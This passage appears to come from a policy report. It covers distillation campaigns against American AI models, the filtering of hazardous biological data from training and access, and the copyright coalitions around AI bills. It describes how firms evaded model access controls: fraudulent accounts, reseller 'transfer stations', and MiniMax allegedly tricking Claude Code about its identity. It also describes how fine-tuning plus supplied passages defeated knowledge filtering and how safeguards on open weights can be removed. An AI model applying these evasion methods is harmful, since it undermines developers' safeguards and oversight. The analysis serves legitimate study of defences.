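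American complaints concern far larger collections than 100,000 answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

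Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on a large new model. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. For comparison, Olmo 3, which he helped to build, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers. But the best models now also learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The model being trained has to make its own attempts at a problem, so its developer needs its own computing power and cannot simply copy another model's attempts.

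A developer at the American AI company Zyphra gives a similar account in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Zyphra distils other models too, mostly because it is much cheaper and less trouble than paying experts to write examples. He regards the copied data as a starting point and thinks the big improvements come from reinforcement learning.

The most careful estimate is in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), though Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. It suggests that distillation might let a company match a rival's general abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a company had a tenth of its rival's computing power and distillation tripled what it could do with it, the company would still have the equivalent of less than a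 third of the rival's computing power.

Officials make much stronger claims. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that abilities gained through distillation might not last as American companies got better at preventing it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development work.

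According to the advisory, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". MiniMax also allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

Its account of which models the companies used is less convincing. The agencies write that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under an open source licence, so Moonshot could train on that model's answers without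 using a false account.

The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot denies that it developed the model through distillation, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. Outsiders cannot settle this from the published evidence, because two models can give similar answers without either being trained directly on the other. They may have learned from the same web pages, or one may have learned from a third model that was trained on the other. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects more developers to use strong open models as teachers, which makes it harder to tell which models a student model has learned from.

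Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities to ordinary industry. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages the technique but does not tell companies to use it on American models.

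One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the technical estimates better. Distillation appears to save Chinese developers substantial work, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of their progress.

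### The security case

Amodei regards industrial-scale distillation as a partial way around chip controls. He thinks it can bring China's models within a few months of America's, but not make them equal. The size of this gap matters to safety researchers who worry about misuse, whoever is trailing. Defenders would have longer to prepare if rivals learned more slowly, though nobody has measured how much longer.

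Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. A distilled model learns from the examples its developer chooses. If Moonshot collects a million programming answers, very few will be refusals, so the new model may learn to program well without learning when to refuse.

This second argument is weaker than the one about the gap. Moonshot can train its own model to refuse harmful requests, as developers do with models they haven't distilled. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, Moonshot has no explanation to copy, although the general skills it can copy, such as programming, can still help with hacking. Once a company publishes a model's weights, people can remove its safeguards, whether or not those safeguards came from the teacher model.

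The military argument does not depend on publication. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, some on military and public security applications. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Reuters finding that a cyberwarfare unit of the Chinese army had distilled GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the example is better evidence of the army's interest than of any great advantage it gained.

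Just Security proposes that the United States respond to distillation in stages, first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then restricting their use of American cloud computing, and finally blocking their assets if they continue. Technical defences alone have not worked, because resellers replace banned accounts within hours. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai think Washington has made distillation a priority partly to bring its own agencies and legislators into line on AI.

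Defences can also harm people who are not distilling anything. The American agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts about one narrow ability, but an independent researcher testing a model's safety may send the same kind of prompts. If the company secretly changed the answers, she would publish wrong results.

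### Is it inconsistent to object to distillation?

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter organised by Nvidia defended distillation as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". They pointed out that developers use it to evaluate models as well as to train them.

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, criticized complaints about distillation in the site's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He found it "rich" that American officials and companies were complaining when those companies had trained their own models on whatever they could get, including, in Anthropic's case, a library of pirated books. Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, have made similar remarks, though both run companies that compete with Anthropic.

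Masnick does not think Anthropic should have had to pay to train on books. He regards training on copyrighted works as a form of reading, and distillation as learning from another model's results, so he considers neither to be theft. He also doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5 in time for Kimi K3, because Fable had been available only briefly. His doubt is reasonable but not decisive, since MiniMax switched its data collection to a new Claude model within a day, and developers can add such data late in training.

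Training on books and training on another model's answers have a lot in common. In both cases, a developer collects text that someone else paid to produce, usually without permission, and adjusts a model's weights until it predicts that text better. The resulting model may take customers from the source. A developer who trains on Claude's answers has the stronger case on copyright, because those answers, unlike the books, had no human author. If Anthropic's training on novels was lawful learning, as Judge Alsup held, a company cannot call training on its model's answers theft merely because the answers were useful and expensive to produce.

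How the developers got the text is a separate matter. Just Security answers the charge of hypocrisy by stressing that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past deliberate restrictions. A company can consistently defend training on other people's words and still object to fraudulent access. Alsup made a similar distinction in *Bartz*, where he allowed the training but not the pirated library. But this reply does not fully excuse American developers, because Anthropic acquired pirated books and some AI crawlers ignore website owners' instructions.

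The two kinds of copying also serve different purposes. A distiller usually wants a model that does the same job as its teacher, while few people use a chatbot as a substitute for a particular novel. American courts take direct competition seriously, and it was a large part of why ROSS lost to Thomson Reuters. But competition helps the developers' moral case more than their legal one, because Westlaw's headnotes, unlike a model's outputs, had human authors and were protected by copyright.

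Just Security finally answers that the government's interest in keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military does not depend on whether American companies behaved well. That is correct, but it justifies restrictions on particular Chinese companies, not a general rule against learning from a model's outputs. It gives no reason to stop the tax firm, or a university that wants to publish a small model trained on a chatbot's answers. An American company that wants to stop them can rely only on its terms of service, and many of the websites it trained on also had terms of service.

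## Should dangerous knowledge be kept out of collections, datasets and models?

Copyright and contracts determine who may copy a text, whether or not it is dangerous. A librarian and a safety researcher could agree about copyright and contracts and still disagree about a scientific paper that might help someone start an epidemic. The librarian's principles favour letting people read it. The safety researcher may wish the journal had left parts of it out, and would probably prefer that language models never learned from it.

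### What to do with a paper on a dangerous virus

In the Freedom to Read Statement of 1953, American librarians and a group of publishers accepted that "ideas can be dangerous" but held that suppressing ideas is fatal to a democratic society. The American Library Association organised its June 2026 guidance on AI around six values, including intellectual freedom.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave safety researchers a term for the risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. Bostrom classes a pathogen's genetic sequence as a data hazard. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail, since news that an experiment worked may be enough to help a capable rival. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws notice to material that is already public. For example, an attacker with countless methods to choose from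 can learn from experts' warnings which ones the experts fear most.

Suppose a university library receives a journal with a paper on how a virus became more contagious. A librarian who follows her profession's norms will shelve the issue and lend it to anyone entitled to borrow it, without asking why they want it. Bostrom's concept does not require her to act differently. He lists ways information can do harm and says explicitly that he is not weighing them against its benefits. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Thousands of other people already have the journal, so removing one copy would protect nobody and might draw attention to the paper.

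The two approaches may well agree about a copy already on the shelf, but they disagree about whether an editor should cut dangerous details in the weeks before publication. Bostrom's concept gives the editor a reason to consider cutting them, while the library tradition treats such cuts as censorship that needs a very strong justification.

### The water-supply disc

In 1999 the US Geological Survey published a CD-ROM about the areas that supply large public water systems. On 5 October 2001, less than four weeks after the attacks of 11 September, it asked the Government Printing Office to have libraries destroy their copies. The Office distributes federal publications to depository libraries, and 335 of the 1,310 had chosen this disc. The Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002) explains that such publications remain federal property,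 so the government may ask for their removal.

The libraries complied reluctantly. Peter Suber, the main drafter of the Budapest Open Access Initiative, called their compliance "cheerless and begrudged" in reply to a claim on the mailing list Politech (2002) that they had complied cheerfully. According to a news story reposted on Politech, someone at one of two Vermont institutions that held the disc folded it until it shattered. In College & Research Libraries News, academic librarians called such restrictions a great concern for students and researchers.

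The order's effect is hard to determine. It applied only to depository copies, so anyone who had obtained the disc another way could keep it. A spokesman for the Survey told The Badger Herald (2002), a student newspaper, that people who could prove a legitimate need would still get the information. The government had therefore replaced open access with vetted access, much as AI companies now do with their most capable models.

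RAND, an American research organisation, later studied federal maps and location data with the Survey as a partner. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* describes how RAND picked the 629 federal datasets most likely to cover critical sites. Fewer than 6% of them looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to replace from other sources. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) adds that the researchers found similar information from more than 300 sources outside the federal government. RAND was testing for marginal risk long before anyone applied the term to open models. Its findings suggest that officials should have checked what else was available before they had anything destroyed, though they do not settle whether the disc was one of the rare exceptions.

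The disc was the only title the Office recalled after the attacks. From the 1995 fiscal year to January 2002, the Office distributed 230,019 titles and recalled 20, mostly because they contained mistakes or were out of date.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed between people. The scientists sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice.

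In December 2011 all 23 members of the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Their main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The journals agreed, though *Science* wanted a written government plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also paused such experiments, at first for 60 days but eventually for about a year.

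In March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish one revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to do the same for the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The revised manuscripts had persuaded members that the viruses were less dangerous than they had thought. But Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012), gave a more practical reason: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job, whereas the Geological Survey had been willing to vet people who wanted its disc.

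Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, so the attempt to withhold details delayed them by about half a year. It had more effect on later research. That March, the White House told agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins before paying for it. In 2013 the health department added stricter conditions for experiments like Fouchier's, including that the virus could plausibly arise in nature. These rules applied at the proposal stage, when reviewers can still prevent the information from being produced. Holtcamp notes that a finished manuscript is virtually impossible to contain. But as Epstein points out, American policy up to 2024 covered only government-funded research.

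Reviews of this kind need not burden many people. In one survey that Holtcamp describes, government scientists reviewed 734 research registrations from 2004 to 2008. They initially flagged about a dozen (1.6%), but on closer examination found none whose results someone could readily use to harm the public.

### Material that libraries already restrict

Libraries and archives restrict access to some of their material. Archivists accept private papers on condition that nobody reads them until the writer's children have died, and they close files that would identify patients. The Library of Congress has published procedures for controlling access to culturally sensitive material relating to Indigenous peoples. For instance, a community may have let an anthropologist record a ceremony in 1920 without intending for strangers to listen to it online.

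Katherine Klosek, who directs information policy at the Association of Research Libraries, thinks these habits can guide AI policy. In Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* (11 May 2026), she writes that the White House has no interest in regulating AI and that arguments over safety, bias and abuse have held up legislation in Congress. She thinks libraries have worked on the same problems for decades. She cites the Library of Congress procedures and a 2010 set of principles under which libraries digitise difficult collections for the public and add context to help people understand them.

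Unlike the flu board, her examples have staff who are used to handling requests under published rules. HathiTrust's secure computing environment is another precedent. But an archivist who closes a file can often consult the people it protects, and may hold the only copy, whereas a paper on a virus could endanger strangers all over the world, and thousands of libraries may hold it. An introduction can put a racist pamphlet in context, but a laboratory method works just as well with an ethical warning printed above it.

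Klosek does not say how a library should judge the danger of a scientific paper, and existing norms give little help. Even the twelve libraries' statement on AI training does not cover widely held published works, according to WashU Libraries. Klosek's argument best supports letting librarians design the procedures after someone with the right scientific training has decided what to restrict.

### Training a model without the dangerous texts

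A developer can keep a paper out of a model's training data without removing it from libraries. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether this makes an open model safer. Developers normally train a model without filtering out dangerous material and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can easily undo the refusal training. The researchers expected dangerous knowledge to be much harder to bring out if the model had never learned it.

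The researchers began with 24,453 scientific documents that others had collected as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. A language model extracted key terms from them. A simple program then flagged training documents that contained at least two of these terms and passed the rest, more than 90%, without further checks. In the stricter version of the method, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

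The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models' knowledge with an existing set of multiple-choice questions about the stand-in subjects. They found that always choosing the longest answer would get 46% right, so they removed questions that a model could guess and also tested the models without showing the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

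The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on the stand-in documents, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, but the models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly weakened the best rival method, did not restore the knowledge.

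Ten thousand steps is a good result but a low barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 to rent at $4 an hour each, and an attacker who had got that far could easily continue. O'Brien and colleagues think a shortage of good training material may become a greater obstacle, since the stand-in documents and their test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. They published their models and code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had filtered out, even though their organisation exists to share AI research.

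The method's main limit is that a filtered model can still use a text somebody gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages. Someone who has the right paper can ask a filtered model to explain it. The researchers reply that this person could have read the paper anyway, so the model adds less than it seems. That is fair for an expert, but a beginner may need the model's explanation to understand the paper.

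Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Other researchers had removed abusive text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to prompt into producing abuse, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 65 times as much text. A much larger model might work out some of the missing biology from the remaining text, but this experiment can't show how likely that is.

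### Grading biological data by risk

Some models learn directly from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, not from papers about them. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, left out viruses that infect people and other complex organisms. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on some of the missing sequences, and its predictions improved. Leaving data out of a model achieves little if anyone can download the data and train the model on it.

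*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data itself. It sorts the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much it might help a model learn something dangerous.

| Level | What it covers, roughly | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
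| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause epidemics in animals | Users whose identity somebody has verified |
| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect people | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Variants of possible pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural strains | Users who have passed screening, in a secure computing environment |

At the top levels, researchers would bring their programs to the data and take away only checked results. HathiTrust scholars already work this way with copyrighted books. Researchers also should not be able to export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, so EleutherAI could not publish such a model. But Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the controls would help open models in general, because developers would have less reason to withhold a model's weights if attackers could not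 get the data they need to retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that attackers would struggle to get suitable data, but they did not test this, because they used a ready-made collection in their own attacks.

They want clear rules written by an independent board, fixed deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal, and the same duties for private companies as for publicly funded scientists. They want to avoid the problems they have seen at the National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data and scientists complain that some refusals look arbitrary.

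Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed this framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls in general at an earlier conference. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science* by some of the same people, repeats the proposal for narrow restrictions and says that open access should continue in almost every field.

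Related proposals apply the idea at other points. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes checking the users of the riskier tools. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* suggests a review before anyone trains a model on sensitive data. An April 2026 memo from EBRC, an engineering biology consortium, argues that controls would let the US government open more of its data, because without them people could combine harmless-looking records to reveal patients' identities or a pathogen's properties.

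### What open-science advocates object to

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia author who otherwise admires the proposal raises a practical objection, that the controls could delay urgent research. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells, and companies were designing vaccines. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. Much of that early work could have fallen under level 3 or 4 of the proposal.

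Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but a board would have had to recognise this outbreak as serious before anybody knew how serious it was. An automatic exemption for any newly discovered human virus would be quicker, but it would also release some data that the board might later regret releasing and that nobody could recall. The exemption is probably still the right choice for a natural outbreak, since the virus is already spreading and researchers need to catch up with it.

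Poorer countries have another reason to be suspicious of such restrictions. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because companies abroad were using such samples to make vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford. If an American board decided who counted as a legitimate researcher, a laboratory in Jakarta might have to apply for data about viruses from its own patients. Access-to-knowledge campaigners would see the similarity between the two cases. Bloomfield and colleagues want other countries to adopt similar rules, and they want public money to help small laboratories comply, but they do not explain how a scientist abroad would appeal against a board's decision.

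Some researchers doubt that the danger justifies restricting access. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), from a group of laboratories that share protein-design software, reports that many consider open biological tools a net benefit to defence, because people can use them to design antitoxins quickly. The largest barrier to misuse is turning a digital design into a working protein. That barrier gives some protection now but is a weak reason to publish data permanently, since laboratory work may become easier.

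The proposal also relies on an uncertain scientific assumption. It puts the strictest limits on measurements of what viruses do because it assumes that a model cannot learn this from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that they would have to revise the levels if this ability became general. Jaime Yassif of NTI says it is an open question whether controls on human pathogens would be enough. Broader controls would affect far more of ordinary biology. The rules would cover only new data, so the sequences that restored some of Evo 2's missing ability would stay public.

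Open science does not strictly require that everyone can download everything. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that data can meet the usual standards for being easy to find and reuse even when access to it is controlled. Scientists who work with medical records already accept such controls. But outsiders cannot easily judge what a model trained on secret data can do, so every restriction makes independent checks of AI a little harder.

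### Withholding from a model and withholding from readers

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* did not take any documents away from readers. A student can still borrow a virology paper, give it to the filtered model and ask questions about it. She loses only a model already trained on the subject. That is a much smaller loss than the destruction of a disc, and librarians who defend the freedom to read have no strong reason to oppose developers who filter training data this way. The access levels for biological data are closer to the older disputes, because scientists without approval could not see the data at the top levels. The access system therefore needs better evidence of danger and a right of appeal.

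Librarians also leave things out. In 1953 the library scholar Lester Asheim said that a selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. A list of forbidden keywords is censorship by that test, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that they preferred to remove too much. But the harm of a gap in one collection depends on whether people can fill it elsewhere. A nurse whose library lacks a book on past epidemics can borrow it from another library. A filtered chatbot may give her a confident wrong answer, and she will not know that the developer removed the subject.

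Developers seldom say much about what they filter out. They could publish the categories, as a library publishes its collection policy. A complete list of the removed documents could draw attackers' attention to them, but a description such as "research on making viruses more contagious" gives an attacker no new information.

The difference between models and readers would shrink if people learned mostly from models, or if a government made every developer use the same filter. O'Brien and colleagues note that their method would work in other fields. Someone who replaced the virus terms with the names of dissidents could efficiently censor a model for political ends, and that model would be just as hard to correct. Librarians could reasonably accept filters that individual developers choose and describe, while opposing any legal duty to filter more than a short, public list of subjects that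 could cause mass deaths.

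## Who sides with whom when copyright is the issue?

Authors and record companies also want developers to disclose their training data, mainly to find out whose work a company copied and ask for payment. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) opposes a leading American bill that would require this. On copyright, library associations side with EFF and much of the technology industry. Actors, authors and publishers are on the other side, and some of them have worked with groups that campaign against catastrophic risks from AI.

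### Re:Create and the fair-use alliance

Library groups and technology companies lobby together through Re:Create, a coalition that campaigns for what it calls balanced copyright. According to Politico, its early members included EFF, Public Knowledge, and trade groups for the wireless and consumer electronics industries. Its first head, Josh Lamel, had been a vice president of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta.

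When Library Futures (2024) joined, the other members it listed included the American Library Association, ARL, the associations of law and medical librarians, EFF, CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association and the free-market R Street Institute. The Open Source Initiative joined in 2025.

Re:Create (2025) backed libraries in a letter to the new Congress, asking for a federal law to stop publishers' licences from overriding the rights that copyright law gives libraries, including for preservation and computational research. ARL thinks such a law is unlikely for now, and libraries would presumably have even less chance of getting it alone. The companies, in turn, can point to schools and archives that need fair use as much as they do.

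In February 2026, ARL and Re:Create held a briefing for Congress on fair use and AI. Klosek and McColgan (2026), in *Public Policy Briefing*, list speakers from Authors Alliance, EFF, the University of Pennsylvania's libraries and a law school. Brandon Butler, who runs Re:Create, moderated the panel, which included no AI company.

The speakers argued that community norms can deal with attribution, privacy and the misuse of personal data better than copyright can. ARL's *Celebrating 50+ Years of Fair Use* (2026) gives the example of journalists, who link to their sources because their credibility depends on it. Fan fiction writers have different customs for giving credit, and a rule that suited one group might not suit the other. These differences are a good reason to keep a single citation rule out of copyright law. The argument for relying on norms is weaker for AI companies, which belong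 to neither group and lose very little if a fan fiction writer disapproves of their conduct.

Butler called fair use "a single, unified right" and wants everyone who relies on it to support one another. This is more a political strategy than a legal necessity, because judges weigh each use separately. For example, ROSS's loss in the case over Westlaw's headnotes did not make HathiTrust's search illegal.

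The allies also cooperate on cases unrelated to AI. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its customers' piracy. ARL, the American Library Association and Re:Create had joined EFF's brief supporting Cox. According to Klosek and McColgan's *Public Policy Briefing* for that month, both library associations also joined an EFF brief defending the right to link to other people's web pages. So did CCIA and Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group that also defends AI training. Its *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* argues against requiring developers to license what they train on.

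### A White House position that both sides welcomed

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration published a framework for national AI legislation. The administration said it believes that training AI on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", but it acknowledged that others disagree and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts.

Klosek and McColgan wrote that the framework "aligns with" the Library Copyright Alliance's position on training. They were right, since the Alliance holds that training is fair use and that Congress does not need to amend the law. They did not know whether the administration would act on its view, for instance by filing briefs in AI cases.

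Rights holders were also pleased. The Copyright Alliance (2026) approved of leaving fair use to the courts and of the framework's support for a market in AI licences. In a statement quoted by Fox News, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also welcomed the framework but insisted that nobody should use its members' performances, voices and likenesses without consent. Each side could expect to win in court, or at least prefer a judge to an unpredictable vote in Congress.

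Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had published a very different draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Under the draft, copying works without permission to train AI would no longer count as fair use, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft would also create an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. *White House proposes new national framework for AI*, published by the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, notes that the fair use provision conflicts with the administration's preference for leaving the question to the courts. Re:Create opposed the draft.

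The Copyright Alliance praised the White House and thanked Blackburn in the same statement, singling out her provisions on training. Wanting judges to decide fair use case by case is hard to reconcile with wanting a statute that decides every case in advance. A year earlier, in *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, Guillermo del Toro, Paul McCartney and many other artists had asked the administration to "uphold existing copyright frameworks" in its AI Action Plan. The library associations were asking for much the same thing, but they expected existing law to allow the training that the artists objected to.

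### Bills that would make developers disclose what they copied

Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act on 10 February 2026. Before releasing a generative model, a developer would have to send the US Copyright Office a notice summarising the copyrighted works in the model's training data. The Office would put these notices in a public database. IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026) reports that the deadline would be 30 days before commercial release and that copyright owners could sue developers who failed to file. The bill would also cover models already in use, but it would not require anyone to buy a licence.

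*Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators’ Work* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists more than 30 endorsers, including SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). It also lists the trade association for scientific publishers, whose members sell the journal licences that libraries buy and complain about.

Klosek and McColgan think the bill's definitions would almost certainly cover libraries that train models for research and teaching. Penalties could reach $2.5 million, and individual librarians might be liable. They also object that the bill has no exception for research or education, though adding one would not satisfy them, partly because libraries often cannot tell whether old material is still in copyright.

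Suppose a library trains a model on two million letters, pamphlets and photographs, and its staff need ten minutes to check the copyright status of each. Checking them all would take about 333,000 hours, or 185 years of full-time work for one person. A large company has far more works to check, but it can hire people to do it or risk a fine.

The bill's burden would depend on details that its supporters and critics describe differently. Klosek and McColgan write that a developer would have to summarise each copyrighted work. Schiff's office describes a summary of all the works, which might let a library describe whole collections at once. Klosek and McColgan also tie the filing deadline to a model's commercial use or lease, so a library that gave its model away might never have to file. Schiff's office refers instead to public release. Klosek and McColgan doubt the bill will pass in this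 Congress.

The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would instead make developers answer individual requests. Under the procedure described in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), a songwriter could get a subpoena for a developer's records by swearing to a good-faith belief that it had trained on her songs. The developer would have to disclose only material containing her works. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied her works unless it proved otherwise, though it could presumably still argue fair use.

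The TRAIN Act would be much easier for libraries, which could wait until somebody asked about a particular work. ARL has not explicitly opposed the act, according to its *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026). Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office, told senators in May that helping copyright owners discover whether developers use their works was a "critically important goal", and called the act a creative way to do it. But she agreed with the libraries that amending the law on fair use seemed premature.

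ARL accepts that transparency about training data builds trust, but says researchers cannot feasibly track the owners of every dataset. Among other supporters of openness, the Free Software Foundation wants developers to publish all their training data, and the Open Source Initiative wants a full description of it. Safety researchers such as Casper and O'Brien want to know what developers filtered out of the data.

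A CLEAR notice would be of little use to safety researchers. It would leave out government reports on viruses because they are in the public domain, and it would not have to mention anything the developer removed before training. But a summary that helped a safety researcher, such as "virology papers, filtered by keyword", would not tell a novelist whether her book was in the data. California already requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. PYMNTS reports that the summaries released so far have contained little detail, and that developers resist disclosure because they fear lawsuits and the cost.

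Open developers have a particular stake in fair use because, if training without permission were illegal, those who disclosed the most would be the easiest to sue. The Allen Institute lets anyone search Olmo-3's training data, so an author can find her article there in minutes and give the result to a lawyer. It would be much harder for her to find it if a company didn't publish its training data.

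### What brought actors and safety groups together

In September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risks. Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) quotes their warning that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction. The entertainers thanked Newsom for having just signed laws to protect actors' digital likenesses, but described SB 1047 as "about protecting everyone". SAG-AFTRA's president and chief negotiator signed too. The union and women's groups also sent Newsom separate letters, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

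SB 1047 offered the entertainers no payment for training and no control over it. But they and the safety groups had some of the same opponents, including Meta, OpenAI and Chamber of Progress, which called for a veto in an AI-generated rock song. The entertainers told Newsom they wanted a leader who would stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". Some organisations asked him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which became California's law on training data. He signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047 a day later.

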